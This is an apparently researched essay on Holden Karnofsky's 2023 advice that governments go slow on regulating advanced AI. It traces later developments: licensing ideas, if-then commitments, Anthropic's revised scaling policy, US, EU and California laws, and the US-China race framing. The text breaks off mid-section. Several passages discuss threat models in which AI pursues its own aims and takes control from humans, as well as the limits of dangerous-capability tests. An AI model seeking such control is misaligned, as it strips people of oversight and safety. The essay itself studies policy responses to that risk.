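# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 advice to governments on advanced AI, and what governments did

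## What Karnofsky advised in February 2023, and why

On 24 February 2023, Holden Karnofsky published a short post, *How major governments can help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), among other things. The post discussed how major governments, chiefly that of the United States, could prepare for AI far more powerful than any that then existed. Karnofsky mainly advised them to hold back, because he thought nobody yet knew enough to regulate well and governments find it hard to undo mistakes. He therefore offered only a few suggestions that seemed unlikely to do much harm.

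### Karnofsky and his interests

Karnofsky began in charity evaluation, co-founding GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much they help people per dollar. Through it he met Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that the three started a project to give away the couple's fortune, which grew into Open Philanthropy. The Carnegie Endowment's staff profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, lists Open Philanthropy among the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015.

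He also had close ties to the companies that governments might regulate. In 2017 the foundation recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that he shared a house with the OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found a rival, Anthropic, where Daniela is president. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025).

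In February 2023, Karnofsky was running a major funder of AI safety while his wife held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky (2023) disclosed the equity in *What AI companies can do today to help*, which he published four days before its companion post on governments. He did not repeat the disclosure in the later post. His advice to delay regulation clearly suited both companies, but other parts of his advice suited them less. He wanted AI laboratories to release fewer impressive demonstrations, and he thought governments might have to force them to adopt strong security. His arguments are short, and his interests are a good reason to check them closely.

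### The most important century

Karnofsky argues that AI could make this century the most consequential in human history, a thesis he calls "the most important century". He told Patel that for most of history, economic growth reinforced itself: more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more resources, and the resources supported more people. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago because people who grew richer stopped having more children. AI that could do everything humans do to advance science and technology would restore the loop, since a richer world could run more of the AI. Karnofsky calls such AI PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and thinks it could pack centuries of technical change into months.

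PASTA is his leading example of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He worries about two kinds of disaster in particular. The AI might pursue dangerous aims of its own and take control from humans, or it might do what its owners want and so give one country or group overwhelming power over the rest.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He based these judgements on several kinds of evidence, which produced different estimates. A survey of AI researchers implied about 20% by 2036. An estimate of when somebody could afford to train a model the size of a human brain gave more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. A third method, based on little more than how long people had been trying to build such AI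 and how much effort they had put in, gave 8% by 2036 and only 20% by 2100.

On 20 February 2023, in the companion post, he called it "at least 10% likely" that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, by early 2033. This was slightly bolder than his 2021 claim, with a date about three years earlier, though both probabilities are minimums and his view may have changed more than they show. Three days later, announcing a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety, he wrote that transformative AI might come within the decade but that he did not think this more than 50% likely. He was therefore advising governments while putting the chance of transformative AI within ten years between 10% and 50%.

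### Three reasons for holding back

Despite these odds, Karnofsky was "honestly nervous" about most ways governments could get involved, and he did not call for urgent legislation.

Karnofsky thought people still knew very little about what the key situations would look like, so he preferred steps that would be useful in many possible futures and had limited downsides. In the companion post, he applied similar reasoning to AI companies. He wanted them to state in advance how they would decide that a system was too dangerous to keep building, but he thought such commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody could foresee the future in enough detail to write binding ones.

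Karnofsky's next reason was what he called stickiness. He wrote that governments have a much harder time than companies getting rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense. He would rather they kept their options open than committed to specific regulations or projects. His point about ignorance depends largely on this claim, since a mistaken rule does limited damage if a government can soon repeal it. He offered no example or evidence that government rules are stickier.

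His remaining worry concerned motive. He distinguished two ways of thinking about powerful AI, the caution frame and the competition frame, and he feared that governments were far too attached to the second. The two lead to very different policies:

| | Caution frame | Competition frame |
|---|---|---|
| What matters most | Avoiding a race that endangers everyone | Which country or organisation builds powerful AI first |
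| Pace of development | Slow down, to gain time for safety research and negotiation | Move as fast as possible |
| Money for AI research | Discourage governments and investors from pouring it in | Steer more of it to the countries and companies one trusts |
| Relations between powers | Build trust, for example through an AI version of the Pugwash conferences on reducing the risk of war | Often adversarial |

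The same action can look vital in one frame and harmful in the other. Someone who fears that a hostile state will build more capable AI first would see a large public programme to build it as a precaution, while someone who fears the race itself would think the programme makes matters worse. Karnofsky took both frames seriously and thought it could matter enormously who led, but he expected people to overrate competition. He gave two reasons in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post of 10 February 2023. People get more excited about helping the good side beat the bad side than about helping everyone avoid an impersonal disaster, and they are too confident about which side is the good one.

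It is easier to grasp that AI is powerful than that it may be dangerous to its own builders. An official who hears a warning about AI and takes in only its power will conclude that people like himself had better build it first. In a footnote to the post on governments, Karnofsky wrote that promoting even productive action on AI raises its profile relative to other issues, and that even a very influential individual finds it much harder to predict what a government will ultimately do than what a company will. An adviser who asks for safety tests may instead get a crash programme to build AI. For this reason Karnofsky told AI companies that they generally should not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, although he thought forming relationships with policymakers could be good.

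The footnote is awkward for Karnofsky's advice to governments, since any official who followed that advice would be paying more attention to AI. He could still reasonably hope that his particular suggestions would do little harm even if a government adopted them for competitive reasons.

### The suggestions

Karnofsky's first suggestion was that governments avoid premature action, and he specifically included ramping up research on how to make AI systems more capable. The warning therefore covered subsidies for AI development as well as regulation.

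Karnofsky also advised governments to build up staff and expertise so they would be ready to make hard decisions later. He had the impression that few people in government were seriously considering the highest-stakes risks and weighing caution against competition. Governments could educate their existing staff and hire people who already understood the subject, while watching for the risk that people would only partly understand the message.

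Karnofsky next suggested avoiding "putting terrible people in power", and remarked that voters can help. He did not say whom he meant. The suggestion follows from his fear of concentrated power, since AI that obeys its owners is only as safe as the owners are, but it has almost no content as policy advice.

His top concrete suggestion was for governments to invest in intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. A government would need to know if another country was close to deploying dangerous AI, and knowing that none was could prevent what he called "premature and paranoid racing". This suggestion serves both frames better than his others do. In the post on jobs, he had singled out countries that had a good chance of developing major AI projects and that outsiders found hard to understand. He thought good information about them could be crucial in choosing between moving cautiously,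 racing ahead and trying to enforce safety standards internationally. Its value depends on the intelligence being accurate and on leaders believing it when it is reassuring.

He finished with four measures that he thought worthwhile and fairly low in risk. One was for governments to fund alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems behave as intended and not pursue dangerous aims. He had in mind the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which together spent over $10 billion a year and strongly influenced what researchers chose to study. He wanted the money to go, ideally, to the most crucial problems. This condition matters because he warned in the post on jobs that most people in the field consider much of their colleagues' work useless at best.

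Karnofsky also said governments could keep their options open for future monitoring and regulation, and he linked to a column as an example. They could build relationships with leading AI researchers and organisations to handle future crises more smoothly.

The last measure was information security. Whoever copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has in effect copied the AI system, and a thief may be much less careful with it than its builder. Karnofsky thought governments were often better than companies at keeping out determined and well-resourced attackers. They could help the key AI companies with security and "even enforce" it. Enforcement would mean compelling companies to act, so his preference for keeping options open already had an exception in February 2023. The exception is understandable, because the weights of future AI will be worth stealing whatever form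 that AI takes.

### Standards and monitoring, for later

None of this was a case against regulation as such. Karnofsky opened the post by saying that governments could play crucial roles in the future, and he pointed to standards and monitoring: tests for whether an AI system is dangerous, with rules against building or using systems that fail, and ways to detect violations. He had sketched in December 2022 how such a regime might come about, and he restated the sketch, slightly altered, in the post on jobs. It ran roughly as follows:

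1. Researchers develop reasonable tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous.
2. The leading AI companies commit themselves not to build or deploy systems that fail.
3. Newer companies feel soft pressure to do the same, because refusing would put off potential employees and investors.
4. Governments write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.
5. Governments watch for dangerous projects, at home and abroad, including projects that use huge amounts of computing power and have volunteered no information about their safety practices.

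Karnofsky cited Google's 2018 statement that it would not design AI for weapons as a precedent for the company pledges. In his December version, a company would pledge to hold back a system that the tests showed to be dangerous. The February version was much stricter because it put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to hold back any system it could not convincingly demonstrate to be safe. He compared the final step, which is stricter still, to the way the United States looks for other states' nuclear weapons programmes without their permission and may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force.

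Governments have no part in the first three steps, except perhaps as funders of research, which is why Karnofsky could want strong regulation eventually but very little in 2023. Work on the tests had barely begun, so a law requiring companies to pass them would have had nothing to refer to. He expected to have more recommendations as standards matured. In his guide to Cold Takes, he called the existing ones preliminary and hoped to publish more policy ideas within months. On leave, he meant to explore safety standards first, with self-regulation at the start and government regulation potentially later.

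In mid-March, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Karnofsky gave an interview to the journalist Kelsey Piper (2023), in *Can society adjust at the speed of artificial intelligence?*. He worried about people "feeling the need to do something just to do something", and he could not yet name specific regulations he was confident would be good. But he called it urgent to work out what a good regime would look like. He was looking for triggers: signs of danger that everyone would agree on beforehand, with commitments to slow down when they appeared.

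### Should governments have waited?

Sam Ward, a reader of the companion post on the forum LessWrong, agreed with almost all of it but did not share Karnofsky's reluctance to involve governments, and was surprised at any suggestion that they should not pay more attention to AI. Ward argued that governments have at least some incentive to serve the public good, whereas corporations have always disregarded the harm they do to others, as with the East India Company's indifference to millions of deaths in Bengal and, in modern times, the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Ward thought a few well-run companies might build better habits into their internal governance, but saw no reason in the history of corporations to expect all of them to. Ward therefore wanted governments to make the risk impossible for AI developers to ignore.

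Karnofsky replied that there was truth in this, but that the downsides of premature government involvement were also big. He referred Ward to a follow-up post that discussed them.

Karnofsky's own writing supported Ward's premise. In the companion post, he had written that a standard corporation could be sued for declining to deploy an AI system that put the whole world at risk, and that companies might need to act against their normal commercial incentives. Ward's historical examples show that companies need outside restraint, but they leave open whether a government that turned to AI in 2023 would have supplied it. The East India Company traded under a royal charter, and governments took decades to act against tobacco.

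Does a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years favour waiting or acting? Karnofsky argued in 2021 that there was no time to wait for experts to agree about AI. He compared the situation to a slow-motion version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which every extra year of action is valuable. That argument is in tension with his 2023 advice to governments.

Suppose a government must either adopt a safety rule now or wait. With probability p, transformative AI arrives within ten years, too soon for a government that waited to catch up. In that case the rule prevents a loss of size S with probability q, and otherwise causes a loss just as large, perhaps by provoking a race. If transformative AI comes later, the rule merely costs C, the price of living with a badly fitting law. Adopting the rule is then better than waiting when

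p × S × (2q − 1) > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose p is 10%. If the rule is certain to help, it is justified when the loss S is more than nine times the cost C. If the rule is only 60% likely to help, S must be more than 45 times C. Anyone who believes, as Karnofsky does, that human control of the future is at stake will readily accept either ratio. But if the rule is as likely to hurt as to help, the left-hand side is zero however large S is, so the rule is not justified.

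So a ten per cent chance of early arrival is ample reason to act for anyone who can tell a helpful rule from a harmful one, but Karnofsky's position in early 2023 was that he could not yet do so. His fear of the competition frame matters most here, because it is the only one of his three reasons that could push q below one half. Ignorance alone makes a rule a gamble, but a government bent on winning a race may turn even a sensible proposal into a harmful one.

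The stickiness of government rules is a weaker reason to delay regulation than it looks. Governments are slow to adopt rules as well as to drop them, and Karnofsky told Piper that most technologies wait a long time for appropriate regulation. If a law takes several years to write and bring into force, a government that expects trouble by 2033 cannot wait until 2031 to begin. Governments can therefore wait too long, and Karnofsky gave no date by which they should act. The closest he came was saying that he would have more to recommend once standards were better developed. Stickiness can also be useful, because a company that can easily drop a rule when it stops making sense can also drop it when it becomes expensive. The early steps of Karnofsky's path relied on voluntary pledges, which carry this risk.

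The same arithmetic supports his low-risk measures much more clearly. Expertise, intelligence, alignment research and security all take years to build. Starting early would waste little if transformative AI comes late, and the measures are more likely to help than to harm if it comes soon. A one-in-ten chance of it arriving within a decade is a strong argument for starting on them at once. He introduced most of them as a few other things that seemed worth doing, and he could have pressed them harder.

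## Early regulation: Karnofsky's changing view and three laws

Within five months of advising governments to hold back, Karnofsky suggested licensing very large training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce the most capable models. In July 2023, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, asked him whether he still thought people should study AI regulation without trying to write the bill. Karnofsky said that at a high level he did (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). He wanted governments to be slow to set up new agencies and to stick to measures that people had thoroughly worked out, but he had grown keener on some policies. He chose licensing when Wiblin asked what he would tell a White House official who wanted to act at once.

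### Licences for large training runs

The licence would require very little at first. A company would tell the government that it was starting a huge training run, and officials could check, for example, whether the people involved had criminal records. Karnofsky compared training a leading model to developing a drug, which is also slow, expensive and risky. Once good tests for danger existed, the government could make passing them a condition of keeping the licence. If he attached one condition from the start, it would be minimum information security.

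In a crisis, a government that already issued licences would only have to change their conditions, while one without licences would first have to pass a law and find out who was training what. In the earlier comparison of acting and waiting, a bare licence keeps C, the harm from a badly fitting law, small, and lets the government put off guessing whether a detailed rule would help or harm.

The proposal is in some tension with the warning he had just repeated, because issuing licences would probably require a new agency or new powers for an existing one. Licensing also tends to favour established companies, which can handle the paperwork, and his wife held equity in two of them. He told Wiblin that he did not feel totally confident about any of it.

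Most of his other ideas also involved gathering information now and deciding later. Governments could track the locations of large models and of the hardware capable of running them, without yet acting on the information. He thought somebody should work out when an AI company is liable for harm that its model partly caused, and what a company must disclose after a bad incident, given its users' privacy. He had no answers to either question. He also wanted to tighten the existing export controls.

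He opposed giving governments broad powers to seize or use AI models, which he thought could cause chaos. Wiblin pointed out that nobody knew which agency, if any, could lawfully stop a training run that the National Security Council thought might lead to human extinction. Karnofsky agreed that this gap was possibly worth closing, but he cared less about preparing for one decisive day. He doubted that there would be a clear one, and thought that if there was, it might come too late. He returned to that doubt in 2026, after more than two years of promoting commitments that depended on recognising such a moment.

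### The danger of a partial pause

In October 2023, Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop making general AI more capable. Regulation would enforce the pause worldwide, covering specialised hardware and new algorithms as well as training runs. The pause might last for decades, with interruptions. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if AI became powerful relatively soon on something like the current course.

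He still did not campaign for a pause, because he feared that a campaign might achieve only a partial one. A government might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving chips and algorithms. When the ban ended, perhaps because nothing terrible had happened and its supporters seemed to have raised a false alarm, developers could use several years of improvements at once. Progress might then be much faster than without a ban, and the international race more intense. A ban in only a few countries might just move researchers elsewhere, and a badly enforced one would slow only the companies that obeyed it.

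Karnofsky tentatively favoured one kind of partial pause, an American law against training runs larger than the existing ones, if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn. Eight months earlier he had worried about the opposite problem, that governments could not get rid of their rules.

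### If-then commitments

He preferred to make pausing conditional. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop what he later called if-then commitments. In these, a developer promises that if a model has a particular dangerous ability, it will have specific safeguards in place, and that it will delay if it does not. People who thought the danger was remote could accept such a promise as readily as people who thought it was close, because they would expect it to require little more than some testing.

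Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example of a commitment that applies if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person in the example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy or even keep the model, and would probably have to pause development as warning signs appeared.

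It is hard to tell when a model has reached this point. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they could build and release the weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that. Testers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or ask the model questions about biology. A model that fails the simple tests is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be, because the tests are much easier than the real task.

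Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to require specific commitments. In his view, companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible in about two years. He expected voluntary promises to fail eventually under commercial pressure, and wrote that governments should regulate AI developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published that December, Karnofsky (2024) again favoured releasing early versions and improving them. This is easier for companies than for governments if he is right that regulations are hard to change once made.

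One reader had objected in 2023 that weak commitments could be worse than none, because politicians who briefly wanted to do something about AI might adopt the companies' own modest rules and consider the issue settled.

### Why Karnofsky gave up the implied pause

Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, after work led by Karnofsky, who was by then an employee. The new version dropped the company's apparent promise to stop training or deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place and moved most of the more demanding ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

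Karnofsky defended the change, saying that he had never meant such policies to make one company pause alone, although he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. He said that some rivals close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. The old policy also seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models' weights against theft by states before the models crossed the next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirement in that time without slowing down drastically, potentially for years. He had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below the thresholds, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

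His most important argument concerns what he called the "grey zone", where a company can no longer show that a model's risk is low but has no compelling evidence that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that one of its models posed little risk of helping people build weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) gave a similar account in announcing the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and more powerful models were out before longer studies finished. If an if-then commitment takes effect when a company can no longer show that the risk is low, the company must stop before it can persuade anyone else to, but a commitment that takes effect only after the risk is proven high may come too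 late.

Several new laws made companies publish policies like the RSP, but none came close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky concluded that governments are much more willing to require what AI companies already do than what none of them do, because officials care a great deal about not slowing the industry. He therefore wanted companies to adopt more safety measures that would slow them only a little, so that laws could later require those measures.

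### The dispute over version 3.0

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's candour but argued that it had broken promises that people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. At least one senior employee had scorned critics who doubted this in 2023. Mowshowitz thought the reversal would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments.

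Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, as his other big projects had. He suspected there was some truth in the complaint about reliance, but he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also pointed out that in his writings he had discussed escape clauses and had relied mainly on regulation rather than voluntary pauses.

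The policy's wording supports the critics. In the first version Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the escape clause originally covered only an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had crossed a danger threshold or was about to. Under version 3.0 Anthropic can cross such a threshold before any competitor does. However, Habryka does not accuse Karnofsky personally of inconsistency, and he agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it.

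Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were at first rather hostile to the change but became more favourable. They would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it would not honour, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. But they fear that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing anything in return. They also think that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder. Another critic complained that Karnofsky treated political will as beyond Anthropic's control, when the company could help create it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky answered that a company that stopped alone in the current climate would look deluded and probably help its rivals raise money. That argument is much weaker against campaigning loudly for laws that would bind every company.

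### Three laws

Governments acted before this debate was settled, and three of their measures can be used to test Karnofsky's claim that government rules are hard to change once they are in place.

President Biden signed **Executive Order 14110** on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the federal government if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any publicly known model had then used. They had to describe their security, say who held the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The Commerce Department could revise the thresholds. The order was close to the first stage of Karnofsky's licence because it required companies to report training runs and hardware but not to pass a test.

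President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal. Republicans had already promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The cause was a change of politics, since Trump cited no new evidence that the reports were useless or that large models were safe.

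The **EU AI Act** came into force in August 2024. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during negotiations as such models spread. Since August 2025, companies that supply these models have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A separate code of practice gives the details, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act. The Act also resembles Karnofsky's licence in that the general duty came first and the detailed methods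 later.

The EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into already regulated products to August 2028. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late and several countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules, and partly to lighten the burden on European business. The delay had little to do with new evidence about the dangers of AI. It does support Karnofsky's advice in one respect, because the EU had set a date for compliance before anyone had finished the standards.

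California's **SB 53**, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It is too early to tell whether California can revise SB 53 sensibly. State officials must recommend any changes to its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year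 after, but only the legislature can make them.

### Federal law and the fight over the states

At the start of December 2026 the United States still had no federal statute on frontier AI. The main threat to state laws like SB 53 was a federal attempt to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)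 points out that none of these measures is a statute.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement centered on notices to the public.

Congress moved more slowly. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which he took from a broader bill and which Trahan co-sponsored (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size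 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In return, states could not impose new duties on AI developers in those areas. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for her version.

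### How sticky were the rules?

So far governments have found it easy to loosen AI rules. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, the EU postponed duties before they applied, and Colorado replaced its law before the main requirements took effect. This makes Karnofsky's reason for delay look weaker than it did in 2023.

These cases only partly test Karnofsky's claim that governments struggle to drop rules that no longer make sense. An executive order is the easiest kind of rule to remove, because the next president needs only to sign another, and a president who cancels a rival's order because the rival signed it does little to refute the claim. The EU, by contrast, had to go through its legislative process just to change some dates. New rules also have few officials or businesses with an interest in keeping them. Karnofsky's later worry, about rules that fall with the next election,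 describes the American experience better, and such reversals may remove useful rules as quickly as premature ones.

### From company policies to transparency laws

In 2022, Karnofsky sketched a progression from tests to company pledges to laws and treaties, and he had the order roughly right. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar ones. California, New York and the EU then drew on these policies in their rules. In the Carnegie paper, Karnofsky thought regulation might take about two years, but SB 53 came only a year after the paper.

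But the tests never became good enough to settle whether a model was dangerous, and no treaty followed. Legislators therefore wrote into law the companies' commitment to have and publish a safety policy, but mostly left out their promise to stop. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models. A large developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and can then continue operating under the weaker version.

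## Racing, chips and intelligence on foreign AI

Governments dropped AI rules more easily than Karnofsky had expected, but his fear about their motives proved more accurate. In February 2023 he thought they were far too attached to the competition frame, the view that what matters most is who builds powerful AI first. Less than two and a half years later, the United States made winning that race its official policy.

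### The American race

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In the opening, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with annotations in *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House declared the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and recalled the country's victory in the space race. Officials promised faster permits for data centres, quicker military use of AI and support for open-source models. In Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025), a technology advocate called the plan critical to outpacing China, while a critic called it a "Silicon Valley wishlist".

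Part of the plan contradicts Karnofsky's first suggestion, that governments should not ramp up research on making AI more capable. In the full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told agencies to prioritize research that could produce new kinds of AI and extend what AI can do. It also asked for research on understanding and controlling models, and for tests of whether the most capable ones threaten national security. The plan had no budget of its own.

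The money came with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy describes it as a project to build the world's most powerful scientific platform (*The Genesis Mission*, 2025). By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). The first year's awards covered 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Contributing companies include Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Karnofsky's employer, Anthropic (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). The programme's chief, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang,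 *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

Genesis mostly pays scientists to use AI, which is not quite what Karnofsky warned against. But in his order, Trump also called for new scientific models and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. These are steps towards PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that automates science. The American government has made them part of a national mission, although Karnofsky wanted governments to approach PASTA slowly.

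The programme has probably done little to speed up AI development in general. American companies had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on developing the most advanced AI, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Karnofsky's advice against public spending on capabilities addressed a fairly small part of the race.

Trump has occasionally added caution to the policy. In September 2026, after meeting the heads of the main AI companies, he announced a voluntary safety pact while also backing more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). He also ordered agencies to call AI "superintelligence". In December he said that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion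 among federal agencies* (2026).

### The case for racing

People who favour competition argue first that leading in AI brings power. The White House argued in its Action Plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. If that is right, a country that holds back will have to follow rules set by others, and may face weapons they have designed.

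They also argue that restraint by one country does not protect it. The columnist Matthew Yglesias, who was himself worried about AI, explained why by contrasting AI with pollution. If strict American rules drive a dirty factory to China, Americans still get cleaner water, but if they let a careless Chinese company build powerful AI first, Americans suffer the consequences along with everyone else (Yglesias, 2022, *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*).

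Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies would slow them by a few years, and that democracies could use this lead to build AI more carefully. This is the best version of the case for restricting chips, because someone who cares only about safety can accept it.

The case for holding China back depends on the leader being willing to give up some of its lead. The White House treats the lead as the goal, and American companies are also racing one another. Anthropic dropped its apparent promise to pause partly because rivals were close behind, and the closest were American. Holding China back does not ease that domestic competition unless a government also restrains the companies at home.

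### From Bletchley to Manchester

Governments have also taken cautious steps. In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the summit did not commit anyone to slowing down. It resembled the AI version of the Pugwash conferences that Karnofsky had suggested, except that politicians and executives attended as well as scientists.

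The consensus did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Britain complained that the text was too vague about national security and global governance.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He said AI was approaching a point at which it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

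- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

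The guardrails would demand a lot of developers if governments enforced them, since nobody can yet guarantee the first. But Burnham has not proposed a limit on how fast anyone may build AI, so a government could endorse all four and keep racing. He also has to win over a reluctant United States and a China with its own ambitions, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), in which the Greek outlet Enikos relays reporting by Politico. Britain hasn't stopped treating AI as a competition either. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* in January, Kendall (2026) said as technology secretary, "We are in a race for the future".

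### One Dutch company

Karnofsky thought governments could prepare to control AI without deciding how. His example was a column by Yglesias, published on Slow Boring on 28 September 2022.

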